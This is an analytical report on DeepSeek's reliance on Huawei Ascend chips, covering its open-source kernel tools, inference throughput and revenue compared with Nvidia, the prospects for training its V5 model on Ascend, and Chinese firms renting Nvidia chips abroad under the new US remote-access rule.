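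Five libraries of finished kernels came with it. 龙 lists them in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*: DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP moves data between chips, FlashMLA handles V4's way of relating tokens, DeepSelect picks out the data the model needs, and TileKernels covers much of the rest. Each matches a library DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek and Huawei also worked together on a linked system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, far smaller than the 8,192-chip SuperPoD. DeepSeek's order would fill 1,250 systems of that size.

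The tools build on CANN, as Uko (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, so DeepSeek still depends on Huawei to fix lower-level faults. But they tie DeepSeek to Huawei less firmly than Jensen Huang feared, because a company that writes its kernels in TileLang can move them between Nvidia and Ascend, in either direction, with less work.

DeepSeek has also reduced the number of kernels it needs to tune. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its paper on the newer model, reports that most layers need only 15 kernels to process a prompt and 11 to generate an answer.

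Shan and Patel (2026) tested an Ascend 950PR in October and, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, called Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on that software by 2028 or even 2027. Their assessment is much more favorable than Yu's experience or Epoch AI's view that CANN is years behind CUDA. Yu's study appeared before the September tools, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably depends on who uses the software, since DeepSeek can write a missing kernel in weeks, while a small company has to wait for someone else to write it.

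### Huawei's results on the older 910C

The most detailed early measurements come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on linked Ascend 910C chips in INT8, a format that stores numbers as 8-bit integers. Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second. It generated 1,943 tokens a second when each user could wait up to 50 milliseconds per token, but only 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds.

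The two limits correspond to about 97 users per chip at 20 tokens a second each and about 8 users per chip at 67 tokens a second each. Serving each user a little over three times as fast cut the chip's total output by almost three quarters, so a figure for tokens per chip is of little use without the speed each user gets.

The paper also reports that the 910C produces more tokens per unit of advertised arithmetic than published results show for Nvidia's H100 and H800. This is a fair measure of how well Huawei's engineers used their chip. But customers buy whole chips, and the measure makes the 910C look better than a chip-for-chip comparison would, because the 910C has less advertised arithmetic. Huawei also chose the test. The 910C has older memory than the 950DT and no FP8 circuits, so its results are at best a rough guide to the newer chip.

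### DeepSeek's own service on the 950DT

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend, along with figures from its live service. The code is part of DeepInfer, DeepSeek's program for running models, which also works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TechNode noted in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that the figures cover two hours and describe DeepSeek's own deployment. According to 钛媒体, DeepSeek said the results put Ascend in the world's top tier for response time and economy.

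The average prompt was about 98,000 tokens long. Half of all users got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and 90 percent within 459. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. A chip generates many answers at once, so 凤凰网科技's headline was wrong to give this as the speed of a whole chip. DeepSeek's published figures do not include a chip's total speed.

At full load, each chip used for prefill processes 26,030 new prompt tokens a second. If V4.1 Flash uses about as many parameters per token as V4-Flash, that is roughly 65 percent of the top 950DT's FP8 peak, which is very good for a live service.

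DeepSeek also gave a much larger number, 929,600 tokens a second, which includes tokens the chip did not have to process. At each step, a coding agent resends the whole conversation with a little new text at the end. DeepSeek stores and reuses its earlier work on the conversation, so 97.2 percent of prompt tokens need almost no arithmetic. Dividing 26,030 by the remaining 2.8 percent gives 929,600. A service with shorter, unrelated requests would benefit much less from this reuse. In October DeepSeek was keeping the stored work for three days for agents and seven for chatbots, according to 卜 (2026), in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*.

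### Comparison with Nvidia

DeepSeek's own comparison is the closest to like-for-like because it concerns the same model. At off-peak prices and 80 percent load, a 950DT brings in 117.9 yuan ($17.60) an hour, 37 percent of the 318.1 yuan for an unnamed "competitor". 赵 (2026) concluded in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that the competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, since DeepInfer supports that generation.

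The real ratio may be higher. In October DeepSeek reported revenue of $38 (about 255 yuan) per chip-hour for a cluster whose chips it did not name. That is 80 percent of 318.1 yuan. If 318.1 yuan is the competitor's revenue at full load, the 950DT earns 46 percent as much at equal load, and DeepSeek's order would match about 74,000 of the Nvidia chips instead of 59,000.

According to 赵, DeepSeek's FlashMLA kernels reach 1,350 teraFLOPS in prefill and 1,024 in decode on a B200, compared with 425 and 372 on an Ascend 950. The Ascend chip therefore runs them 31 to 36 percent as fast, even though its peak BF16 speed is only about a fifth of the B200's. This is because the kernels use 98.5 percent of the Ascend chip's peak in prefill and 86.1 percent in decode, but only about 60 and 46 percent of the B200's.

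Those percentages also suggest that DeepSeek has the 32-core version of the chip. Both imply a peak of about 432 teraFLOPS, which that version's matrix circuits should reach in BF16. The 36-core version would reach 487. Shan and Patel add that Huawei pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, so DeepSeek's chips may have weaker memory too.

Independent tests of Nvidia's chips use other workloads. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · GPU 对比* uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. A GB200 handled 9,584 tokens a second when each user got 42 a second, and 5,562 when each got 115. AMD's MI355X has similar peak speeds on paper but handled only 1,571 and 288 at those per-user speeds. Software and the links between chips can evidently matter more than a chip's specifications, which is why DeepSeek's work on both is valuable to Huawei.

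SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* lists 71,955 tokens a second for Nvidia's B300 on a test that imitates coding agents. A total that high almost certainly includes prompt tokens that the chip only had to look up.

| Chip | Model and number format | Speed or time limit for each user | Tokens a second per chip | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | R1, INT8 | Not applicable (prefill) | 6,688 read | Huawei and SiliconFlow |
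| Ascend 910C | R1, INT8 | 50 milliseconds per token | 1,943 written | Huawei and SiliconFlow |
| Ascend 910C | R1, INT8 | 15 milliseconds per token | 538 written | Huawei and SiliconFlow |
| Ascend 950DT | V4.1 Flash, format not stated | First token in 277 milliseconds (median) | 26,030 read, without cached tokens | DeepSeek |
| Nvidia GB200 | V4-Pro, FP4 experts | 42 tokens a second | 9,584 | SemiAnalysis |
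| Nvidia B300 | V4-Pro, FP4 | 50 tokens a second | 71,955 (coding agents) | SemiAnalysis |

Chips from different makers in the table ran different tests, so the ratios between their results are meaningless. V4-Pro uses almost four times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash, and some rows count only new or written tokens. A fair independent test would run V4-Pro on the 950DT with SemiAnalysis's prompts and speed targets.

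### How many tokens a day?

DeepSeek's rate of 26,030 new prompt tokens a second allows a rough estimate for Ulanqab. Suppose all 160,000 chips run V4.1 Flash with December's software and mix of requests. Half of them read prompts, the other half write answers and keep up, and all run at 80 percent load day and night. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster would read

80,000 × 26,030 × 0.8 × 86,400 ≈ 144 trillion new tokens a day.

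If 97.2 percent of prompt tokens still come from storage, the total is about 5,100 trillion tokens a day, 33 times the 155 trillion that DeepSeek reported for its cluster in October. The table changes one assumption at a time. The V4-Pro estimate assumes that speed is inversely proportional to the number of parameters used per token, and that V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion.

| Assumptions | New prompt tokens a day (trillion) | All prompt tokens a day (trillion) |
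|---|---|---|
| As above | 144 | 5,100 |
| Only a quarter of the chips read prompts | 72 | 2,600 |
| 90 percent of prompt tokens come from storage | 144 | 1,400 |
| V4-Pro instead of V4.1 Flash | 38 | 1,400 |

The number of tokens written is harder to estimate. If the other 80,000 chips each wrote 1,943 tokens a second, the 910C's rate with R1, they would write about 11 trillion a day at 80 percent load. With 52 billion requests a day, each answer would average about 200 tokens. That is enough for many of the steps a coding agent takes, but not for long reasoning. For longer answers, DeepSeek would have to move chips from reading to writing, which would lower the totals in the table.

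At December's revenue per chip, the full cluster would bring in about 165 billion yuan ($25 billion) a year, roughly 25 times DeepSeek's annual sales rate in September. A chip bought for 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about three months. Both figures assume that paying customers use the chips' full capacity. To keep all 160,000 chips this busy, DeepSeek would need far more demand than it has now, or would have to use many of them for larger models and free users.

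## Whether DeepSeek can train its models on Ascend chips

DeepSeek can probably train a large model on Ascend chips in 2027, but it has not yet shown that such a model would be as good as one trained on Nvidia's chips. Its first known attempt failed in 2025. Since then, Huawei has released a chip designed for training, and a team in Shenzhen has refined DeepSeek's largest model on older Ascend chips. Bloomberg's sources said in September 2026 that DeepSeek had no current plan to train on the 160,000 chips for Ulanqab, while later reports described plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend. Both accounts can be true, because V5 might need far fewer chips and DeepSeek could train it at another site.

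### Why training is harder than inference

DeepSeek and Huawei took about three days over the 2025 Lunar New Year to get the V3 and R1 models running inference on more than 3,000 Ascend chips, according to a book on Ascend cited by the financial news agency 财联社 in *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). In inference, each group of chips can work alone.

In training, all the chips work on one set of parameters. Each group of chips processes its share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can start the next step until the update is complete, so one slow chip or link delays all the others. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training V4 with Ascend chips, divides the time for a step into four parts:

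step time = computation + communication that computation does not hide + pipeline waiting + other stalls

Pipeline waiting occurs because different chips hold different layers of the model, and the chips with later layers have to wait for results from the chips with earlier ones.

Training also takes more memory than inference. Inference can store each parameter in one byte or less, while training usually needs a working copy of each parameter, a more precise copy, the latest correction and a running record of past corrections. *DeepSeek-V4* describes Muon, a training method that keeps one such record for most of the model. At a typical 12 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 200 chips that have 96 gigabytes each, leaving no room for the text being processed.

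A chip failure also disrupts training more than inference, because a training run normally stops and engineers have to restart it from the last saved copy of the model. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a run on 1,000 chips will stop about every 44 hours, and a run on 10,000 chips about every 4.4 hours.

Small numerical errors are harder to notice. Near 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding a correction of 0.001 to a parameter of 1 changes nothing. A thousand such corrections should double the parameter but would leave it at 1. Engineers avoid this by adding the corrections to the more precise copy of the parameters. They also have to check that every kernel rounds and adds numbers accurately enough, because a faulty kernel's errors enter the parameters during training and affect every later step, whereas in inference they spoil only some answers.

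### DeepSeek's attempts in 2025

According to press reports in August 2025, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Huawei had engineers on site to help. James lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between the chips and gaps in CANN, Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

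The failure is good evidence that DeepSeek had serious trouble, but James does not give the size of the model, the number of chips or how far the runs got, so it is unclear how close DeepSeek came to succeeding. The chips must have been from the older 910 series, since the 950 series came out in 2026.

The Information reported, apparently in late August 2025, that DeepSeek had decided to train some smaller models on Huawei's chips and keep using Nvidia's for its largest ones. It cited three people with knowledge of the effort. This fits the R2 report. A small model needs fewer chips, so training involves fewer breakdowns and less communication between chips. DeepSeek does not appear to have named any model it trained on Huawei's chips.

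The available evidence suggests that DeepSeek also trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek developed most of the kernels for V4's training on Nvidia chips, and the unnamed US official who spoke in February 2026 said DeepSeek had trained its latest model, probably V4, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the method of spreading experts that DeepSeek tested on both makers' chips helps most with tasks such as "rollouts", in which a model writes practice answers that are used for learning in a later step of post-training. Writing those answers is inference, so DeepSeek could produce them on Ascend chips and adjust the model's parameters on Nvidia chips.

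### The post-training of V4-Pro in Shenzhen

On June 5, 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a research team had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the partners were Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other local research institutions. The team adjusted all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters instead of using the common shortcut of leaving them fixed and training a small set of new ones.

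Tom's Hardware called the team "Huawei-led", but a Chinese article by 林, *国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练* (2026), names the institute first and Huawei last among its partners. It also describes the team as a third party, so DeepSeek did not do this work itself.

James objected that the announcement came without benchmarks, a running time or any measure of how efficiently the team had used the chips. Some of this information was already in the Chinese coverage. According to 林, the run lasted more than 1,500 steps without interruption and used over 30 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. The institute's team published much more detail in July, in *SLAI T-Rex*.

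The team started with a publicly available setup, in which V4-Pro's calculations used only 11.67 percent of the chips' peak speed. Communication took 52 percent of the chips' working time. About 25 percentage points of that went to combining partial results across chips, and about 19 to passing data between chips that hold different layers. Sending tokens to their experts took less than 8 points because Huawei's 384-chip systems have fast links.

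V4's attention step, which relates tokens to one another, also caused delays. To reduce computation on long texts, the model picks out a few earlier parts of the text for each token. Those parts are scattered through memory, so the chips spent most of this step finding and moving data while their arithmetic circuits were largely idle. The step took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication. By contrast, ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chips' matrix circuits more than 90 percent busy.

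The team divided the work differently among the chips, moved some tasks between the chips and the ordinary processors, and rewrote the slowest kernels, partly with an AI agent. These changes raised the chips' speed to 34.22 percent of their peak, almost three times the starting figure and close to the 35 percent Huawei advertises for much larger clusters.

The benchmarks show that the chips did the training correctly, at least for a narrow purpose. The team specialized the models in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, by training them further on documents from the field and then on 10,000 worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.16 to 77.33 percent. The smaller V4-Flash gained 11.27 points to reach 71.81 percent, about 4 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini. Serious numerical errors would probably have prevented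 such gains. But almost all of the models' knowledge came from earlier training, and four tests in one field can't show whether their general abilities suffered.

The run was also far smaller than the pre-training of V4-Pro, the long first stage in which DeepSeek built the model from text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, so the total was at least

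6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

At 34 percent of peak speed, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 408 days to do this. Pre-training on Ascend in a reasonable time therefore requires at least ten times as many chips, and a team that kept 1,000 chips running without interruption could still struggle to do the same with 10,000.

### Models built on Ascend from the start

Huawei has pre-trained Pangu models of its own at that scale. In April 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra from scratch on 8,192 Ascend chips and 13.2 trillion tokens. The model uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token, so training took about 10.7 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the estimate for V4-Pro. A month later Huawei described Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters and, like V4, is a mixture-of-experts model. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported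 using 30 percent of their peak speed.

Other Chinese developers have made similar claims. The voice and language company iFlytek says it trains its Spark models on Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. Zhipu AI said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend. GLM-Image is far smaller than V4-Pro, so its training is weak evidence about whether Ascend can handle runs with ten thousand chips.

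The Pangu results are good evidence that Ascend chips can pre-train a large model, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek can use them to do so. Huawei could design Pangu to suit its chips and get help from the engineers who built them. It also reported the results itself while trying to sell the hardware. Shan and Patel write that despite Pangu, Huawei has "no frontier lab to prove their chip can train" leading models. Huawei would gain much more from a successful DeepSeek run than it did from Pangu, because other developers already build on DeepSeek's models and could compare the new one with its predecessors.

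### The plans for V5

Liang Wenfeng told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, The Information reported in September, citing two people. He almost certainly meant the 950DT, which was due that quarter.

In October The Information reported that DeepSeek was also helping to shape Huawei's future chips. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* adds that Huawei engineers had been working in DeepSeek's offices on faster AI calculations, better data transfer between chips and more efficient training. It also reports that DeepSeek intended to begin training on the 950DT by the end of 2026, and that Huawei was expected to supply it with most of the newer Ascend 960DTs, with deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. The article doesn't give the number of 960DTs, so "most" could mean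 a small first batch.

In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek asks chipmakers for enough power to run a chip's arithmetic, memory and links at full load together, since chips otherwise slow down to stay within their power limits. It also asks for faster signals between chips, but advises against adding more link speed than is needed for communication to finish while the chips calculate. Chip designs take years to reach production, so the work in DeepSeek's offices is more likely to improve later Ascend chips than the 950DT.

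The V5 plan became public on November 3, when 财联社 reported, citing several people in the industry, that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Ascend. The report didn't name a chip model or a date. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) credits the same news to STAR Market Daily, which belongs to 财联社, so it adds no independent confirmation. A day later, Li wrote in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that the Ascend 950 would be the "core training hardware" (*DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). That wording doesn't rule out using other chips for part of the training.

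The table shows how many chips such a run might need, using V4-Pro's pre-training as the measure. It assumes the chips reach 34 percent of their peak BF16 speed, as in Shenzhen, and that each fails once in five years. The 950DT figures are for the 32-core version, which DeepSeek appears to have.

| Ascend 950DTs used | Share of the Ulanqab order | Time to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training | Average time between failures |
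|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 74 days | 4.4 hours |
| 20,000 | 13% | 37 days | 2.2 hours |
| 40,000 | 25% | 18 days | 1.1 hours |

The times leave out interruptions, and the largest cluster would probably take longer than shown because communication tends to grow with the number of chips. Training partly in FP8 could shorten all three times. V5 may be a bigger model than V4-Pro. If it needed four times as many operations, training it on 40,000 chips would take about 74 days. DeepSeek would also have to set some chips aside for experiments well before the main run.

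### Do the reports contradict Bloomberg?

Bloomberg's sources, as relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), were referring to the chips for one data center, which should not open before late 2027. If DeepSeek trains V5 during 2027, it will probably do most of the work elsewhere, perhaps in leased data halls, with 950DTs that Huawei delivers earlier.

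The number of chips fits this explanation. If Huawei delivers chips regularly from January 2027 at the rates estimated earlier, DeepSeek will have 20,000 after one to four months. It could train V5 on them and then move them to inference. The 160,000 chips could still be described as "for inference" because most of them would only ever be used for that.

The dates are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources described no training plan in early September, yet by mid-October DeepSeek reportedly planned to start training on the same type of chip before the end of the year. DeepSeek may have changed its mind after seeing the first chips, or Bloomberg's sources may have known only about Ulanqab. "Training" in October could also have meant training small models or post-training, since only the November report specifies pre-training. The reports would contradict each other if DeepSeek had already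 reserved part of the 160,000 chips for V5 when Bloomberg published its report, but no published account indicates that it had.

Liang's remarks are the best evidence that DeepSeek seriously wants to train on Ascend, because he runs the company. But he was raising money at the time, and The Information heard about them secondhand. The V5 story may come from a single group of industry sources, some of whom could have a commercial interest in Huawei's success. DeepSeek does not appear to have confirmed any of these plans. In October it was still looking for ways to get advanced Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes, and it could fall back on them as it did with R2.

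### What would a convincing demonstration contain?

To show that it can train its models on Ascend chips, DeepSeek would have to pre-train a large model on them from random starting values and do all later training on them too. If it built the main model on Nvidia chips and refined it on Ascend, it would only repeat what the Shenzhen team has done. It should also disclose whether it used Nvidia chips for the experiments that led to the final design, because a developer can fix most of a model's problems in small trial runs before the large run begins.

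Engineers would want to know how many chips DeepSeek used, for how long, how often the run stopped and how much work it lost each time. DeepSeek published such figures for V3, which took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. With the same figure for V5, outsiders could calculate what share of the chips' peak speed the run used. A successful run at 10 percent would prove that Ascend chips can train V5, but it would take more than three times as much chip time as a run at 34 percent.

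DeepSeek could test for numerical errors by training a smaller model twice, once on Ascend chips and once on Nvidia chips, with the same data and starting values. The prediction errors should fall along nearly the same curve in both runs. If the Ascend curve drifted upward or jumped, the cause would be the chips or their software. Other developers would learn more from this comparison than from a high benchmark score for V5, since better data or a better design could make up for worse hardware.

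If DeepSeek releases V5 for download, as it usually does, outsiders can test the model's abilities but can't tell from its parameters which chips DeepSeek used to train it. For that they would have to rely on DeepSeek's logs and training code, or on another developer who ran the code on Ascend and got similar results. Independent confirmation would be especially valuable because DeepSeek, Huawei and the Chinese government would all benefit from announcing a success.

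## How much Nvidia computing Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese companies have rented, or arranged to rent, tens of thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips outside China. The largest known plan, by ByteDance, would provide about as much raw computing power as the 160,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly wants. For companies with such rentals, Huawei chips at home mostly add to their Nvidia computing rather than replace it. DeepSeek itself has no publicly known rental abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies.

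### Using chips without importing them

A data center company outside China legally buys and installs Nvidia chips, and a Chinese company pays to use them. The Chinese company's engineers log in remotely and upload their code and training data. The chips never enter China, but the engineers can easily download the finished model there. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is about 850 gigabytes, which takes about two hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

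For years US export controls let Chinese companies rent chips abroad because the controls covered only shipments of goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a license to buy chips for its own data center in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caijing, listed three ways a renter could still break US law: renting without permission while on a US blacklist, hiding behind a shell company, or moving the chips to China.

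People in the data center business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad and run them in China. Training benefits most from Nvidia's faster chips and more mature software. Chinese data rules also favor this arrangement. A company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data", or personal information on more than a million people, out of the country. Text collected from public websites is less likely to require an assessment than the conversations of a chatbot's Chinese users. China has no general ban on training abroad, and officials have reportedly encouraged companies to keep their Nvidia chips in foreign operations.

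Not every company divides its work this way. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, reportedly asked European data centers mainly about inference capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

### The known deals

The best-documented rental is ByteDance's in Norway. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) traced it through company filings. Nscale, a British company, rents the chips to Spring, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filing for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) put the number of chips at 2,304, citing the Financial Times.

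Nscale has since agreed to more, bringing its deals with Chinese companies to about $3 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). ByteDance also leases capacity in Iceland, and Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. Nscale discussed a deal with Alibaba but does not appear to have completed one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) credits these figures to the Financial Times, so the two accounts are not independent.

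Nscale has not published the total number of chips, but the value of the deals allows a rough estimate. If a GB300 rents for $4 an hour, a four-year lease costs about $140,000, so $3 billion would pay for about 21,000 chips. Lower prices or shorter leases would mean more chips.

Other providers have planned larger rentals to Chinese firms. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had contracted, through an intermediary, for most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips owned by the Japanese company Datasection. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, with hardware worth more than $2.5 billion. It is unclear how many of those chips are running.

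The table uses Nvidia's published speeds to convert the deals into H100-equivalents. A B200 equals about 2.3 H100s in BF16 arithmetic, and a GB300 equals about 2.5. Each equals about 2.4 H100s in memory bandwidth. The Datasection row uses the B200's figures for all 15,000 chips, so it is an upper estimate of Tencent's part.

| Tenant and place | Chips | H100-equivalents, BF16 speed | H100-equivalents, memory bandwidth | Timing |
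|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | 2,304 B200 | 5,200 | 5,500 | In use in 2025 |
| Tencent, Indonesia | about 6,000 GB300 | 15,000 | 14,000 | Planned, no date published |
| Tencent, through Datasection | up to 15,000 Blackwell | 34,000 | 36,000 | Contracts reported in December 2025 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | about 36,000 B200 | 82,000 | 86,000 | Plan reported in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | 160,000 Ascend 950DT | 69,000 to 88,000 | 191,000 | First part of site due late 2027 or early 2028 |

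The 36,000 B200s in ByteDance's plan for Malaysia would match DeepSeek's 160,000 Ascend chips in total arithmetic speed but have less than half their total memory bandwidth. DeepSeek's own measurements suggest that its cluster would serve V4.1 Flash about as well as 59,000 B200s. ByteDance's chips would therefore do roughly 60 percent as much of that work as DeepSeek's cluster, and the chips Tencent plans to lease in Indonesia would do about 10 percent as much.

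The bigger difference is that rented chips can be available sooner. ByteDance was using its chips in Norway about two years before DeepSeek's first building is due to open, and a provider with chips already installed can serve a new customer almost immediately. New rentals in Southeast Asia may take longer. Nvidia told partners there that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

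Moonshot may also have rented a large number of chips. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, alleged on social media that Moonshot had trained a model on GB300 chips in Thailand, Caijing reported. Caijing did not say how many chips were involved.

### What share lies abroad

There is too little public evidence to estimate reliably how much of Chinese companies' computing is outside China. The closest figure is a count of data centers. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times analysis, which found that at least 29 of 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand belong to companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers. Some of these data centers also serve other customers, and the count doesn't measure how much computing Chinese companies have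 in China.

Caijing reported that contracted data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor had grown from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. It also noted that Nvidia bills about 22 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, who install almost all of the hardware elsewhere. Neither figure shows Chinese firms' share.

The four rentals in the table total at most about 59,000 chips. Even if each rented chip matched five average cards, these deals would equal only about 7 percent of the 4 million AI cards that IDC counted in China in 2025. The true share is probably higher because many deals are private. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). At about $40,000 for a B300, that would buy up to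 110,000 chips, nearly twice the total from the four deals. Alibaba planned to spend more abroad than Tencent did.

### Does DeepSeek rent abroad?

No published account appears to tie DeepSeek to a particular rental outside China. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was seeking remote access to American chips through data centers in Southeast Asia. The official did not identify a data center, and the claim does not prove that DeepSeek rented any chips. Liang (2026), in *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute*, saw the company's job advertisements as a sign that it wanted more than rented capacity. The rentals that other sources describe are in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

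DeepSeek may have rented Nvidia computing abroad without anyone reporting it. ByteDance's deal in Norway was largely unknown until Nscale prepared to sell shares. But before its first outside funding in June 2026, DeepSeek had less money for such deals than ByteDance or Tencent. Cloud companies that depend on Nvidia for more chips may also have avoided DeepSeek because US officials had publicly accused it of evading export controls.

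Renting Nvidia chips abroad would be a poor substitute for the Ulanqab cluster, because running inference in Malaysia, for example, would send Chinese users' conversations out of the country. Rented chips would suit training V5 better. If DeepSeek rents none, it relies more than its larger competitors do on Ascend, or on whatever Nvidia chips it already has in China.

### The rule of November 2026

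Congress was the first to try to restrict these rentals. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it controls exports. The bill was still before the Senate in August, according to Caijing. In June, two House members also introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

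Commerce officials had begun checking Southeast Asian rentals by August, and pressure grew in November over the smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies expected new restrictions and were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad. Four days later, the administration issued the rule without waiting for the Senate.

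The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts rentals by regulating the chips used to provide them. A seller needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China. A data center that already has the chips also needs a license if it later takes on such customers. Officials review applications case by case rather than rejecting them all.

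Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 330 B200s, summed across all the sites a landlord runs as one linked system. ByteDance's Norwegian rental is about seven times that threshold. At 34 percent of their peak BF16 speed, 330 B200s would take about 14 months to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training, so a company could still rent enough chips for experiments but not enough to train a large model in a reasonable time. To match the inference capacity of DeepSeek's Huawei order, it would need to rent chips in nearly 180 separate data centers of that size.

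The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users. This helps ByteDance and Alibaba much more than DeepSeek, which has no large business of that kind. The exemption also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

Providers that already rented computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Nscale must apply to keep serving ByteDance (Faisal, 2026, *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*). Losing access to Nvidia's next chips would probably cost a growing provider more than losing one customer. The restrictions would matter less to a provider that doesn't plan to buy more chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's assertions about earlier rentals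 legally contestable.

As of early December 2026, Chinese companies can still use many of the chips they rented before the rule, but large new rentals need a US license. It is not yet clear how many licenses the Bureau will grant or how strictly it will enforce the rule.

### Should Washington allow the rentals?

Republican congressman Michael Lawler, who introduced the remote access bill, argued that renting gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). ByteDance can compute just as fast on a B200 in Norway as it could on one in Beijing. If Kratsios is right about Moonshot, rentals helped a Chinese company train a model that performs nearly as well as the best American ones.

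Supporters of rentals can answer that the US has more control over chips abroad than over chips in China. It can press a foreign provider to end a lease, but it can't switch off an H200 in a Chinese data center. Events in the first weeks of the new rule support this argument. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that losing foreign capacity could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year, AsiaOne reported. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

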